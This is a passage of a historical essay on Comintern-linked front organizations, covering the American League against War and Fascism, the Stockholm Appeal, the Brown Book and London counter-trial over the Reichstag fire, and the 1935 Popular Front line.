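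Moscow did not order the merger. The German communist Alfred Kurella, whom the Comintern had appointed secretary of the Amsterdam committee, gave his account in a 1936 statement that Müller quotes. He wrote that in July 1933 he, the whole communist fraction in the committee and the French party's political bureau had wanted to combine the two movements, although this went against the Executive's latest instructions. The Comintern later decided that he had been right, but removed him for repeatedly acting on his own. Kurella probably did not invent this account, because he wrote it in Moscow when admitting disobedience was dangerous.

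The Comintern's control was therefore loose enough for its own people to defy it over a major decision, though this did not give the other members much more say. The two bureaus formally approved the merger in a joint session, but the earlier dispute over it was between communists. Even Münzenberg, who belonged to the fraction leading the Amsterdam movement, complained that nobody had asked him.

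His letter also describes how Moscow tried to supervise a delegation to an anti-war congress in Shanghai. The Comintern first pressed him to send it quickly and to recruit an English member. Two days before the delegation was due to leave on 14 July 1933, Moscow telegraphed him to stop. The Englishman then telephoned the Chinese and Japanese legations, and after he received assurances about safety, the delegation decided to go. Moscow telegraphed its permission a day after the delegation left. Münzenberg complained that such muddles endangered the Englishman's trust, which he had only just won.

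In public, the World Committee described its movement as "independent of party". LONSEA's *World Committee against War and Fascism* reproduces the entries containing this description from international handbooks of 1936 and 1938. The entries list subsidies among the committee's income but not who paid them. They also list committees in 45 countries, including Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, where no such committee could have worked openly. The British Labour Party considered the organization a communist front and banned its own members from it.

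### The American League against War and Fascism

The League, the American section, was by far the largest organization campaigning against fascism in the United States in the 1930s. Its founding congress in New York, which ended on 1 October 1933, drew 2,616 delegates from 35 states, according to *Aid the victims of German fascism!* (Braskén, 2021). The organizers had planned a congress against war, modeled on the one in Amsterdam, and added opposition to fascism with the merger in Europe. In November the League launched an illustrated magazine, *The Fight*.

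The League's first chairman was J. B. Matthews, a former Methodist missionary and a member of the Socialist Party. The secretary, Donald Henderson, was a communist who had taught economics at Columbia University. When Matthews left, Harry F. Ward, a professor of Christian ethics, replaced him, and Earl Browder, the general secretary of the American Communist Party, became a vice-chairman. The League fits the usual account of a front, in which an outsider presides and a communist runs the office, except that Browder's position was public and he reported to the Comintern that his party had led the founding congress openly.

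The League was also open about its sympathy for the Soviet Union. Its *Manifesto and Program of the American League Against War and Fascism* (Daily Worker, 1934) traced war to monopoly capitalism and said that only the Soviet Union had removed this cause. One of its ten points was to support Soviet peace policies and oppose "all attempts to weaken the Soviet Union", and another was to win over the armed forces. The manifesto warned against trusting the League of Nations, which the Soviet Union had not yet joined, and described Roosevelt's whole program as "permeated by preparedness for war".

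Members could less easily see how far the party regarded the League as its own to use. In February 1934 the party's newspaper, the Daily Worker (1934), told party units to lead anti-war meetings from 12 to 22 February and to "activize" other organizations, particularly the League, which it called the American Committee. Local party leaders in Cleveland, Minneapolis, Los Angeles and Milwaukee closed committees for the victims of German fascism because they thought these competed with the League. Braskén treats the closures as a misfortune for the relief campaign. They also show that party officials felt entitled to dissolve one committee to benefit another.

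### The Madison Square Garden rally

The League depended on socialists and communists working together, but the Communist Party still held to the line of class against class. On 16 February 1934 the Socialist Party filled Madison Square Garden in New York with 18,000 people to protest against the Austrian government's attack on Austrian socialists. Communists under Robert Minor and Clarence Hathaway, the editor of the *Daily Worker*, broke up the meeting. Braskén puts their number at 1,000 to 2,000, and Bush (2015), in *February 16*, at about 5,000. People threw chairs from the balconies and the noise drowned out the speakers. A contemporary report, JTA's *Jewish Acticities in the Metropolitan Area*, called the outcome a near riot.

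Twenty-five writers and other sympathizers, including John Dos Passos and Edmund Wilson, signed an open letter condemning the communists. Matthews resigned from the League, as did six other Socialists on its national executive. The League replied that it had played no part in the incident and called the resignations "pure and simple desertions". It argued that a member could properly resign only if he or the League had given up the fight against war and fascism.

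This reply was correct about the League's formal responsibility, but it did not address the Socialists' problem of sharing an executive with members of a party that had just attacked their own party's meeting. An independent League would have had good reason to condemn the disruption, if only to keep its chairman, but the League criticized him for leaving. Matthews later worked for the congressional committee that investigated communist organizations and became one of the best-known witnesses against the League.

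### Seven million members

The League recovered from the split and grew. *The American Peace Movements* (2002), a sympathetic history, says the League could claim over two million members through affiliated organizations by 1935. By the end of the decade it claimed to represent more than 7 million people, about 350 times the roughly 20,000 who paid dues to the League itself.

The larger number was affiliated membership, which included everyone in the organizations that had joined the League and could count the same person several times. A New York garment worker who belonged to a union, a mutual insurance society and a church group would be counted three times if all three affiliated, even if she had never heard of the League. If the city's labor council also joined, she might be counted a fourth time through her union.

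The figure may have been true, and churches and unions counted their support in similar ways. It was a count of organizations whose officers, or a majority at some meeting, were willing to be associated with the League. Their support was useful because a friendly union could distribute leaflets, lend a hall and send delegates. At the League's 1937 convention, labor delegates held 413 of the 1,416 seats, or 29 percent, according to *The American Peace Movements*. Communists boasted that 30 percent of all organized labor was represented there, which is a different measure from labor's share of the seats. The count of seats is better evidence because delegates had to attend to fill them.

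*The Fight Against War and Fascism*, from New York University's Tamiment Library, accurately describes the League as a Communist Party initiative with a very broad membership that included trade unions and African American civic organizations. The League's effect on policy is hard to identify. For example, it campaigned for the United States to sell arms to the Spanish Republic, but the American embargo stayed in place until the Republic had lost the war.

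### From collective security to "The Yanks Are Not Coming"

In 1937 the League changed its name to the American League for Peace and Democracy. By then the Soviet Union wanted an alliance with the Western powers against Hitler, and the League, which had attacked Roosevelt's armaments in 1933, called for joint action against aggressors. Many people with no connection to Moscow changed their minds in the same years because Germany had become more dangerous, so a member could still reasonably believe that the League was responding to events.

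The League had been calling for resistance to Hitler, but its leaders would not condemn the Soviet Union for signing the 1939 pact with him. Non-communists left the League, as they also left the student movement. In October the congressional committee published the names of 563 federal employees from the mailing list of the League's Washington branch, although being on the list did not prove membership. The League dissolved itself early in 1940.

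That September, communists and their allies founded the American Peace Mobilization at a large rally in Chicago. Its chairman was John B. Thompson, a clergyman, and its executive secretary was Frederick Vanderbilt Field, a wealthy supporter of the Communist Party. The organization opposed conscription and aid to Britain under the slogan "The Yanks Are Not Coming". In the spring of 1941 its members began picketing the White House around the clock.

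Non-communists also opposed aid to Britain, including pacifists and conservative isolationists, and the isolationist America First Committee was far larger than the American Peace Mobilization. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 gave these non-communists no reason to change their minds, but the American Peace Mobilization reversed its position within weeks. It renamed itself the American People's Mobilization and demanded more aid to Britain and the Soviet Union.

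It had called off the White House picket on 21 June, a day before the invasion. Some critics took this as a sign of advance warning, which is unlikely because the attack surprised Stalin himself. The reversal afterwards is much better evidence of who set the policy, because the only important change was that the Soviet Union was now fighting on Britain's side. Britain's need for help and the moral objections to war were the same as before.

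### The Stockholm Appeal

After the war the peace campaign became larger than anything the Comintern had attempted. A World Congress of Partisans of Peace met in Paris and Prague in April 1949, and its permanent committee became the World Peace Council the following year. The chairman was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning French physicist and open member of the Communist Party. Müller sees the 1949 congress as repeating the Amsterdam plan, with famous people on the platform and the decisions made elsewhere. The resemblance is clear, but the 1932 instructions cannot establish who decided what in 1949. The movement expelled its Yugoslav members after Stalin broke with Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, which is better evidence of Soviet influence.

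The committee met in Stockholm in March 1950 and issued an appeal of a few sentences. The appeal demanded a ban on atomic weapons under strict international control, declared that the first government to use them against any country would be committing a crime against humanity, and asked people everywhere to sign. Many people who disliked the Soviet Union could agree with every word. But a ban would have weakened the United States more than the Soviet Union. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, and the appeal did not mention conventional forces, where the Soviet Union had the advantage in Europe.

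The organizers of the Stockholm Appeal claimed 273 million signatures during 1950 and later nearly 500 million. About two thirds of the larger total came from the Soviet Union, which supplied about 115 million, practically its whole adult population, and China, which supplied more than 200 million. The communist governments of eastern Europe added tens of millions more. In these countries, officials and workplace committees organized the signing and refusing was risky, so the signatures are very weak evidence of public opinion. In Poland, the authorities held the Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal to sign against them.

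The western signatures are more informative, although nobody checked them independently. The French organizers claimed about 14 million, or a third of the country's population, which is hard to believe. But even half that number would include many people who had not voted for the French Communist Party, which won over five million votes in 1946. Most of these signers probably did oppose the atomic bomb.

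No government changed its policy because of the appeal. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 1,000 in 1953, and the Soviet Union kept building its own. American officials worried about public reaction abroad when they considered using atomic bombs in the Korean War, which began in June 1950. The petition may have added to this worry, but Hiroshima had also contributed, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

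In the United States the appeal led to a trial. W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black historian and civil rights leader, headed the Peace Information Center, which circulated the petition there. In 1951 the government prosecuted him and four colleagues for failing to register as agents of a foreign organization. The Center and the committee in Paris clearly had the same aim, but the prosecution had not shown that the Center took instructions from the committee, so the judge acquitted the defendants before they had to present a defense.

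In 1989 the World Peace Council acknowledged that about 90 percent of its funds came from the Soviet Union. It survived the loss of that income and still exists, with headquarters in Athens.

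## The Brown Book and the London counter-trial of 1933

On the night of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, fire destroyed the debating chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutchman, inside the building, and he confessed to setting the fire alone. Hitler and Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, immediately blamed the communists. The next day President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that ended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. Within weeks the police and Nazi stormtroopers had arrested thousands of people, mostly communists.

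The government charged four communists along with van der Lubbe. One was Ernst Torgler, who led the party's deputies in the Reichstag. The other three were Bulgarians, Blagoi Popov, Vassil Tanev and Georgi Dimitrov, whom the police had arrested in Berlin on 9 March. Dimitrov had quietly managed the communists at the Amsterdam congress and would lead the Comintern from 1935. The police did not realize at first that he ran the Comintern's bureau for western Europe.

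Many foreigners suspected from the start that the Nazis had set the Reichstag fire. Before midnight an Austrian correspondent cabled Vienna that Hitler's own hirelings had done it, and the American ambassador later reported that "nobody believes the official version". The communist exiles who gathered in Paris built on this suspicion, and by September they had named suspects, described a route into the building and obtained the verdict of well-known lawyers.

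### The World Relief Committee

Willi Münzenberg's network founded the World Relief Committee for the Victims of German Fascism in Paris in early April 1933. According to Braskén, it aimed to help Hitler's opponents and keep world opinion informed about the terror. It had French, German and British sections within days, largely because the International Workers' Relief already had people in place. Isabel Brown, secretary of the British section of the Workers' Relief, led the British committee with Dorothy Woodman of the Labour Party. Lord Marley, a Labour peer, chaired the first international meeting on 16 April. The committee's own report listed the physicists Albert Einstein and Paul Langevin as honorary presidents.

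It is doubtful that Einstein agreed to head the committee. Rabinbach (2008), in *Staging Antifascism*, writes that he headed it in name only and had not consented. Later in 1933, the London publisher Victor Gollancz issued *The Brown Book of the Hitler Terror and the Burning of the Reichstag* as the work of a committee "under the presidency of Albert Einstein". Einstein protested when newspapers also named him president of an inquiry into the fire. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Prof. Einstein to Take Position in University*, he said he had first learned of the inquiry from those reports. He may still have lent his name to the relief work in April, since his protest concerned only the inquiry. But he repeatedly denied any part in the book, and the Nazi press kept attacking him over it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazi Press Continuing Attacks on Einstein*.

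In *Willi Munzenberg*, Gruber finds "a single pattern" in the committees and congresses that Münzenberg organized from Paris. Prominent non-communists acted as sponsors, the members and representatives came from many countries, national and local bodies affiliated with the center, and the work consisted of publicity and fundraising. The relief committee fits this description well. But Gruber's pattern covers only what an ordinary member could see. It leaves out the person who ran things from day to day, who at the relief committee was Otto Katz, a communist.

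The American branch was the National Committee to Aid the Victims of German Fascism. Its secretary, Alfred Wagenknecht, had helped found the American communist movement and also ran the American section of the International Workers' Relief. In the summer of 1933 the branch circulated a pledge to oppose the persecution of Jews, boycott German goods and support asylum for refugees. A liberal could sign it without having any view of the Soviet Union. By March 1934 the branch had committees in 25 cities, but Wagenknecht told Earl Browder that only half were "functioning fairly well".

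The American committee's main achievement was its speaking tours. Lord Marley spoke in 13 cities in February 1934, and Wagenknecht complained to Browder that local communists in most of them had given little or no help. That July Münzenberg addressed 16,000 people at Madison Square Garden. He then toured with Kurt Rosenfeld, a former Prussian justice minister, and Aneurin Bevan, a Labour member of the British parliament. Bevan saw on the tour that communists had much more influence over the American committee than over the British one. He still attacked the Labour Party in October for blacklisting the organization, so he was clearly a witting supporter. Bevan, Marley and Woodman eventually had to give up their posts, and the American committee dissolved in 1935.

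### Otto Katz and the writing of the book

Katz, a German-speaking Czech Jew, had been business manager of a left-wing theater in Berlin and had worked for the International Workers' Relief in Moscow. He used several names, including Breda and André Simone. The FBI and some former colleagues thought he was a Soviet agent, though Rabinbach knows of no direct evidence that he worked for the Soviet secret police. He remained a communist until 1952, when the communist government of Czechoslovakia hanged him after a show trial. Under interrogation he still insisted that his efforts had got the Brown Book finished.

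His co-editor was Alexander Abusch, a German communist, and several exiled writers worked with them. Arthur Koestler, then a communist, followed reactions in the British press and Parliament and for a while edited daily bulletins for newspapers. Abusch remembered starting the book in a rush in early August. Some work almost certainly began earlier, because the exiled Social Democrats' newspaper reviewed the book on 20 August, and Abusch also recalled choosing John Heartfield to design the cover in May.

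Münzenberg had cleared the campaign with the Comintern's political secretariat in April, and he went to Moscow in late July to settle the plans. The Comintern gave him little beyond its approval. On the eve of the trial its propaganda chief, Béla Kun, complained to Piatnitsky that he did not even have a room for the project. Rabinbach attributes the lack of support to Stalin's hope that Germany would remain a partner. He thinks Münzenberg was also trying to persuade the Comintern's leaders that a campaign against fascism was worth backing.

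In the Brown Book, the exiles accused Joseph Goebbels of planning the fire and Göring of directing it. They claimed that stormtroopers under Edmund Heines had entered the Reichstag through a tunnel from Göring's official residence and left van der Lubbe behind to take the blame. The book also documented concentration camps, torture, the persecution of Jews and the destruction of the trade unions. This material probably made the case about the fire more persuasive, because readers who already knew of the beatings had some reason to trust the rest.

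Koestler later admitted that the group had no direct proof and had relied "on guesswork, on bluffing". In *Der Reichstagsbrand*, Tobias (1962) quotes this admission and also quotes Maria Reese, a former communist deputy who knew Lord Marley. The foreword appeared under Marley's name, but according to Reese he contributed only his title. The exiles appended protests by André Gide, Sherwood Anderson and other writers.

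### How many copies?

The usual figure of 600,000 copies in 23 languages by 1935 comes from Münzenberg's own illustrated weekly. Koestler wrote of "millions" within a few weeks, which Gruber calls an exaggeration. Rabinbach counts 24 languages and more than 55 editions but suspects even half a million copies is too high. European History Online's *The Brown Book of the Reichstag Fire and Hitler Terror* mentions 135,000, which may cover only some editions. Couriers smuggled copies into Germany inside the covers of Goethe and Schiller. Münzenberg's weekly put their number at 15,000.

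Even the highest plausible total is modest compared with the weekly's sales before 1933. But the book had respectable commercial publishers, Gollancz in London and Alfred A. Knopf in New York, and the Gimbels department store featured it in its advertisements. Newspapers also carried its charges to people who never bought a copy. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's review, *Who Set Fire to the Reichstag?*, urged readers to spend on the book the money they saved by not buying Hitler's memoir.

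### Six days in London

The relief committee had also assembled an International Legal Commission of Inquiry of eight jurists from seven countries. According to Tobias, none of them was a communist. The British barrister D. N. Pritt presided, and the American member was Arthur Garfield Hays, who had helped defend the anarchists Sacco and Vanzetti. The hearings opened on 14 September at the Law Society in London. George Bernard Shaw declined an invitation, remarking that a prisoner's fate was sealed once people used him as a stick to beat a government.

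About thirty witnesses and experts appeared. Some of the best testimony came from people outside the Communist Party. The Social Democrat Rudolf Breitscheid and the journalist Georg Bernhard had both known Torgler for years and could not believe he had set fire to the Reichstag. Other witnesses were less impressive. One, identified only as W. S., testified that he had seen van der Lubbe's name on a list of homosexuals introduced to Ernst Röhm, the leader of the stormtroopers. The jurists dismissed him as "not very reliable". Three of the jurists also heard sixteen witnesses in the Netherlands, and Tobias says all of them were hostile to van der Lubbe.

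Torgler's German lawyer, Alfons Sack, had flown to Paris beforehand to ask for any evidence that would clear his client. He spent five hours with the Swedish jurist Georg Branting, Katz and others, but received none. Tobias concludes that the evidence did not exist. The organizers had good reason to protect their witnesses, because the Nazis had sent five relatives of a former chancellor to concentration camps over an article he published abroad, but that does not explain why they could not give Sack copies of documents with the names removed.

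Vincent de Moro-Giafferi, one of the French jurists, had already made up his mind when he took his seat as a judge. Three days earlier, on 11 September, he had told a crowd of 15,000 in Paris that Göring was the real arsonist.

The commission announced its conclusions on 20 September, a day before the German trial opened in Leipzig. It found that the four communists had no connection with the fire, that van der Lubbe could not have acted alone, and that there were strong grounds to suspect leading Nazis. This gave the international press an alternative verdict before the German judges had heard any evidence. The commission met again in December and repeated its main findings three days before the Leipzig judgment. It could then take credit if the court acquitted the four, and a conviction would cause an outcry.

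### Why the Leipzig court acquitted four men

The trial ran from 21 September to 23 December, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The court sentenced van der Lubbe to death and acquitted the four communists. Gruber credits Münzenberg, writing that the judges acted "under pressure of an aroused international public opinion".

Göring, Goebbels and many other witnesses appeared at the Reichstag fire trial mainly to rebut the Brown Book, which Goebbels called "the sixth defendant". The whole court traveled to Berlin to watch van der Lubbe retrace his route. By answering the book's charges in such detail, the court gave newspapers a reason to repeat them.

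But the prosecution had a weak case. It had to show that van der Lubbe, whom Kendall (2001) describes as a left-wing critic of the Comintern, had acted on the orders of people loyal to it. The prosecutors dropped the accusation against the three Bulgarians before the judgment. Evans, in *The Conspiracists*, adds that Dimitrov outargued them and reduced Göring to incoherent rage, and that the presiding judge was a conservative but not a Nazi. Even if the judges were giving in to foreign opinion, they acquitted the four only for lack of evidence and still held that communists had planned the fire, an accusation the London jurists had rejected.

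Some of the pressure also came from outside Münzenberg's network. Crozier (1933), the editor of the *Manchester Guardian*, planned in *Copy letter from William Percival Crozier to Frederick Voigt* an analysis of the trial that would leave out the London inquiry. He thought the obstacles to a proper defense and Göring's interference were enough to criticize.

The relief committee later campaigned for Ernst Thälmann, the German party's leader, again using speaking tours, mass meetings and telegrams. It had a better-known prisoner to defend, but the Nazis held Thälmann until they killed him in 1944. Hitler, furious at the Leipzig verdict, had set up new courts to avoid another like it. Foreign protest may have encouraged the Leipzig judges to insist on evidence, but it could do little for Thälmann because the Nazis did not have to try him before such judges.

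The police kept the four men in custody after their acquittal. The Soviet Union gave the Bulgarians citizenship, and on 27 February 1934 the Germans put them on a plane to Moscow. Torgler had received similar publicity but had no foreign government to claim him, and he went to a concentration camp. Soviet diplomacy therefore explains the Bulgarians' release better than public opinion does.

### What was true in the Brown Book

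| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The Nazis were torturing opponents, persecuting Jews and destroying the unions | True. Evans considers the victims' accounts of brutality undoubtedly genuine |
| The four communists had no part in the fire | True, as far as anyone has been able to show |
| The Nazis used the fire to crush their opponents | True |
| The arsonists used the tunnel from Göring's residence | Very unlikely. Steam pipes almost filled it, and there were locked doors at the end |
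| Edmund Heines led them | False. He was speaking at an election meeting in Gleiwitz, in Silesia |
| Ernst Oberfohren, a leader of Hitler's Nationalist allies, left a memorandum blaming the Nazis | False. Someone else wrote the memorandum |
| Van der Lubbe was one of Röhm's lovers | No credible evidence |

The exiles may have believed some of the false claims at first, but they kept defending them after learning that they were untrue. Hays asked one of his communist contacts to check the newspapers from Heines's district, and the papers confirmed that Heines had given the speech. In a later pamphlet, Katz still suggested that Heines might have had time to fly to Berlin and back.

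The exiles treated van der Lubbe worst of all. Rumors that he was a police agent had begun before the book came out. *Reichstag Fire Trial*, a New Zealand newspaper report of August 1933, repeated a story that the Dutch communists had expelled him as a provocateur. Kendall writes that Münzenberg sent Katz through Germany and the Netherlands to look for discreditable material. In the book, they called him a "small, half-blind love slave", relying on readers' prejudice against homosexuals to explain why he would have obeyed the Nazis. Another former communist, Erich Wollenberg, said Münzenberg had privately admitted that the book contained inventions, and gave the link with Röhm as an example. His account is second-hand, but it agrees with what Koestler wrote about the group's methods.

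Van der Lubbe had left the Communist Party, and he hoped the fire would start a revolt against Hitler. If he was telling the truth, there had been no Nazi conspiracy, so the exiles had to discredit him to make their case. They campaigned for the other defendants but not for him. The Nazis executed him in January 1934 under a law they had passed after the fire.

Most historians now believe van der Lubbe's claim that he acted alone. Tobias first set out the case for a lone arsonist in *Der Spiegel* in 1959 and 1960, and the historian Hans Mommsen supported him. Evans summarizes the main evidence: investigators found no trace of flammable liquids, passers-by heard breaking glass just before the flames appeared, and van der Lubbe never changed his story under long interrogation. The Nazis also planted no proof of a communist plot, which would have been strange if they had planned the fire to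 incriminate communists.

The American historian Benjamin Carter Hett reopened the question in 2014. He wrote for the History News Network that documents available since the 1990s made new conclusions possible, and he argued in his book that stormtroopers were involved. Evans replied that Hett had no evidence that van der Lubbe had met any stormtroopers before the fire.

Some evidence of such contact appeared in July 2019, when German newspapers published a sworn statement from 1955 by Hans-Martin Lennings, a former stormtrooper. Lennings said that he and his comrades had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag that evening and had noticed a smell of burning when they arrived. Tobias had a copy among his papers but never used it, which counts against his thoroughness. The statement is one man's recollection after 22 years, and it is hard to reconcile with the sound of breaking glass. In 2023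 researchers exhumed van der Lubbe's remains in Leipzig to test an old theory that the Nazis had drugged him for the trial, though even proof of drugging would not establish who set the fire.

A lone arsonist remains the most likely explanation, though Lennings's statement makes it somewhat less certain than it looked in 2014. If stormtroopers did help, the Brown Book was right about Nazi involvement only by luck, since Heines was in Gleiwitz and the memorandum was a forgery.

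### What the jurists knew

The eight jurists did not all know the same amount about who had organized the inquiry. Gaston Bergery, who drafted the London conclusions, supported the relief committee's French section, so he must have known. Pritt stayed close to communist causes for decades, and in 1957 the East German city of Leipzig honored him for his work in the World Peace Movement. Neither man seems likely to have changed his vote on learning that Münzenberg was behind the commission.

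Hays knew much less. His first invitation was a telegram from an American lawyer in Moscow, and he reached Europe a day before the hearings. In Paris he asked a Bulgarian lawyer to name the members of the committee for the Bulgarians' defense. The lawyer answered "We", then "A group of people interested in defending these innocent men", and Hays gave up asking. He then observed the trial in Leipzig, where communists visited him every few days, each calling himself Mr. Glueck. When the Paris committee kept pressing him to make Sack accuse the Nazis, Hays threatened to leave. He later wrote that he had begun to suspect leftists of using him "as a pawn".

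Despite what he learned, he still believed the four men were innocent, and he said so again in *Reichstag Trial*, a press report of October 1933, after hearing the evidence in both cities. His conclusion did not depend on the organizers' honesty, because Breitscheid and Bernhard had vouched for Torgler independently and the German prosecutors had failed to prove their case.

The finding against the Nazis depended much more on witnesses Katz had selected. If the jurists had known this, they should have asked for someone to speak for van der Lubbe and checked Heines's alibi before announcing their suspicions. Hays did become more cautious. In December he cabled the German prosecutor that there was no direct evidence of accomplices, but that if van der Lubbe had any, they "must have been Nazis". Tobias goes too far in taking this to mean that Hays had recognized a lone arsonist. That same week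 Hays spoke at a mass meeting, and The Harvard Crimson's *Hays Says Defendants Innocent in Reich Fire* (1933) reported that he claimed the accomplices must have been Nazis. Its headline left out the "if". The organizers did not invite him to the commission's final session.

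## The Popular Front line of 1935 and its use in France and Spain

At the end of 1933 the Comintern was close to ruin outside the Soviet Union. Hitler had destroyed the German party, the largest in the West. According to McDermott and Agnew's *The Comintern* (1996), only 16 of the 72 parties represented at a meeting of the Executive that winter were still fully legal. Apart from the Soviet and Chinese parties, the biggest were now the French and the Czechoslovak, with barely 30,000 members. Speakers at the meeting still attacked the social democrats, but less than two years later the Comintern was offering an alliance to them and to liberals.

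Münzenberg's committees had been recruiting liberals for years. Under the new line, the Communist parties themselves began signing agreements with other parties and supporting their candidates.

### Why the line changed

Hitler's victory did not by itself change the policy. On 7 April 1933 the French and Czechoslovak party leaders, Maurice Thorez and Klement Gottwald, telegraphed Moscow to urge talks with the socialists' international. The Executive refused and, on Stalin's instructions, ordered every party to step up its campaign against the socialists. It kept to this policy for another year.

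The main pressure came from France. On 6 February 1934, a demonstration by far-right leagues in Paris turned into a riot that killed several people. Socialist and communist workers feared a repeat of events in Germany, and on 12 February they took part together in a general strike. Local communists then defied their leaders by joining anti-fascist committees with socialists. On the day of the strike, Austrian social democrats took up arms against the authoritarian government in Vienna. They lost, but their uprising made it harder to argue that social democrats would never fight.

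The Soviet government was meanwhile looking for protection against Germany. It joined the League of Nations in September 1934 and signed a treaty of mutual assistance with France on 2 May 1935. Two weeks later it signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia that required Soviet help only if France helped first. Both treaties made it important to Moscow who governed France and how well armed the country was.

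French communists had to change their position on defense quickly. Kendall recalls that at the Amsterdam congress of 1932 they had called a vote for a war budget "a dishonour and a crime". In May 1935 Stalin told the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, that he fully approved of France's defense policy. Within a day the party was putting up posters that read "Stalin is Right!"

Kendall concludes that the Popular Front was designed to win mass support for the new Soviet foreign policy. The dates only partly fit this explanation, since the French communists signed a pact with the Socialists in July 1934, nine months before the Soviet treaty with France. It is also not clear that a stronger French left would have helped Soviet diplomats, because the French politicians most hostile to Germany tended to come from the center and right. McDermott and Agnew see a clear match between the Popular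 Front line and Soviet foreign policy only from late 1934. Foreign policy is a better explanation for why Stalin accepted and kept the new line than for how it began.

### Paris, Dimitrov or Stalin

Historians long had little evidence about what caused the change. Haslam, in *The Comintern and the Origins of the Popular Front 1934–1935*, quotes an earlier specialist, Daniel Brower, who had asked this question and wrote that "the answer remains obscure". Documents from Moscow have since allowed historians to separate the decision to reach an agreement with the Socialists in the summer of 1934 from the decision to approach the liberals that autumn.

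Georgi Dimitrov did the most to bring about the agreement with the Socialists. He arrived in Moscow in February 1934 as the hero of the Leipzig trial, and Stalin soon proposed him as head of the Comintern. On 2 May Stalin told him to choose for himself what to say and write, as long as nobody blamed Stalin for the disasters of the previous line. Nine days later Dimitrov told Thorez that the walls between communist and social democratic workers had to come down. Thorez had suggested talks a year earlier, but by now he obeyed the existing line and seems to have resisted the change for several weeks. His party adopted the new policy in late June. It also expelled Jacques Doriot, the mayor of Saint-Denis, who later founded a fascist party. Doriot had been demanding unity with the Socialists since February and had refused a summons to Moscow.

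Dimitrov was an unlikely reformer, since he had run the Comintern's Berlin bureau while the German communists treated the Social Democrats as their main enemy. Kendall holds him directly responsible for keeping them to that policy, and notes that the Bulgarian edition of his selected works includes nothing he wrote between July 1929 and March 1933. But McDermott and Agnew cite a letter he sent to Moscow in the autumn of 1932, proposing a common struggle without making communist leadership a precondition. He may well have doubted the old policy even while enforcing it.

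Stalin recorded his view in the margins of a letter Dimitrov sent him on 1 July 1934. Dimitrov had asked whether it was right to treat social democracy everywhere as the main support of the bourgeoisie, the property-owning class. Stalin replied, "In Persia, of course not," but said it was right in the principal capitalist countries. He was letting Dimitrov experiment with a policy even though he rejected its premises.

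Thorez took the second step in October 1934, when he called for an alliance that would include the middle classes and the Radicals, who despite their name were a moderate party of small property owners and provincial politicians. On the morning of 24 October a Comintern delegation, including Gottwald and the Italian communist Palmiro Togliatti, tried to talk him out of a speech he was to give that evening in Nantes, where the Radicals were about to meet. He gave it anyway, and the term "Popular Front" dates from that speech. Some of the Comintern's leaders had been considering approaches to middle-class parties since August, and its agent in Paris, Eugen Fried, probably supported Thorez. The Executive's presidium approved the French policy in December, after a bitter debate.

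In Marxistarkiv's *Dimitrovs dagbok*, a Swedish publication on Dimitrov's diary, the editor reports a consensus that Thorez staged the turn to the Popular Front. That is right about October but wrong about May and June, when Dimitrov had to push him. Höbel, in *Il Comintern e l'Europa occidentale (1919-1935)*, more defensibly claims that the European parties contributed to the line up to 1934–35. All of them needed Stalin's permission, which he gave slowly and could withdraw.

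The Seventh Congress met in Moscow from 25 July to 21 August 1935, with 513 delegates from 65 parties, and ratified what the French had already done. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1935) gives the text of a resolution of 1 August in which the delegates approved "the political line and the practical work" of the Executive over the past seven years. Dimitrov asked them to change course the next day. The leadership had quarreled over the new policy for months, but in his reply to the debate on 13 August, Dimitrov (1935) remarked that none of the speakers had objected to it.

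### What Dimitrov offered, and what he kept

The main report, Dimitrov's *The Fascist Offensive and the Tasks of the Communist International* (1935), defines fascism narrowly as the open terrorist dictatorship of the most reactionary part of finance capital. On this definition, fascism served only a handful of magnates, so nearly everyone else was a possible ally. Dimitrov proposed a united front of communist and socialist workers within a broader People's Front, or Popular Front, that also included peasants, shopkeepers, artisans and intellectuals, together with the parties they voted for, such as the French Radicals.

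Dimitrov offered the socialists apparently generous terms. His only condition for joint action was that it be directed against fascism, the employers' offensive and the threat of war. He promised not to attack anyone who supported the united front. Communists would defend "every inch" of democratic liberty in capitalist countries. They would support the election of a Labour government in Britain, although they expected no socialist measures from it, and they were ready to support a Popular Front government in France.

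He also answered the socialists' objections. To those who called the united front a maneuver, he replied that they should expose it by taking part honestly. This was a fair debating point, but the suspicion had a basis, since Zinoviev had told the Executive in 1923 that the offer of unity was a maneuver. To those who said communists wanted dictatorship, he answered, "We make no such proposal now," which left open the possibility of proposing it later.

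Dimitrov blamed the Social Democrats for Hitler's victory and admitted only that the communists had made mistakes, such as underestimating fascism. He did not mention, probably because of the condition Stalin had set, that the Comintern had ordered its parties to treat social democrats as the main enemy.

Revolution remained the stated goal. Dimitrov told the delegates that a Popular Front government might become a form of transition to it. Communists should press for such a government when the state was too disorganized to prevent it, the masses were in revolt against fascism but not yet ready for insurrection, and many socialists were demanding ruthless measures. He said the government should control the banks and production and replace the police with an armed workers' militia. As a warning, he cited Saxony in 1923, where communists had joined a left-wing government. He said they had behaved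 like ordinary ministers when they should have used their posts "primarily for the purpose of arming the proletariat".

Dimitrov said that even a good Popular Front government could not bring "final salvation," and that communists had to tell people so frankly. In the London edition of 1935, from which McDermott and Agnew quote, he added that only Soviet power could bring it. The Bulgarian edition of 1972 lacks this sentence, which makes the speech somewhat milder.

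A full merger of the two workers' parties had stricter terms than joint action. The socialists would have to break with the bourgeoisie, accept revolution and a dictatorship of the proletariat in the form of soviets, refuse to support their own governments in an imperialist war, and adopt the communists' internal discipline.

The text therefore gives little support to Riddell's view that the congress in effect gave up socialist revolution. After the Soviet press printed the final resolution on the report, Bullitt cabled Washington that it contained "a full general program for world revolution". McDermott and Agnew's reading that Dimitrov changed the tactics but kept the strategy is closer. The communists' conduct in Spain would show, however, that tactics can last long enough to matter more than the strategy.

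### The Trojan horse

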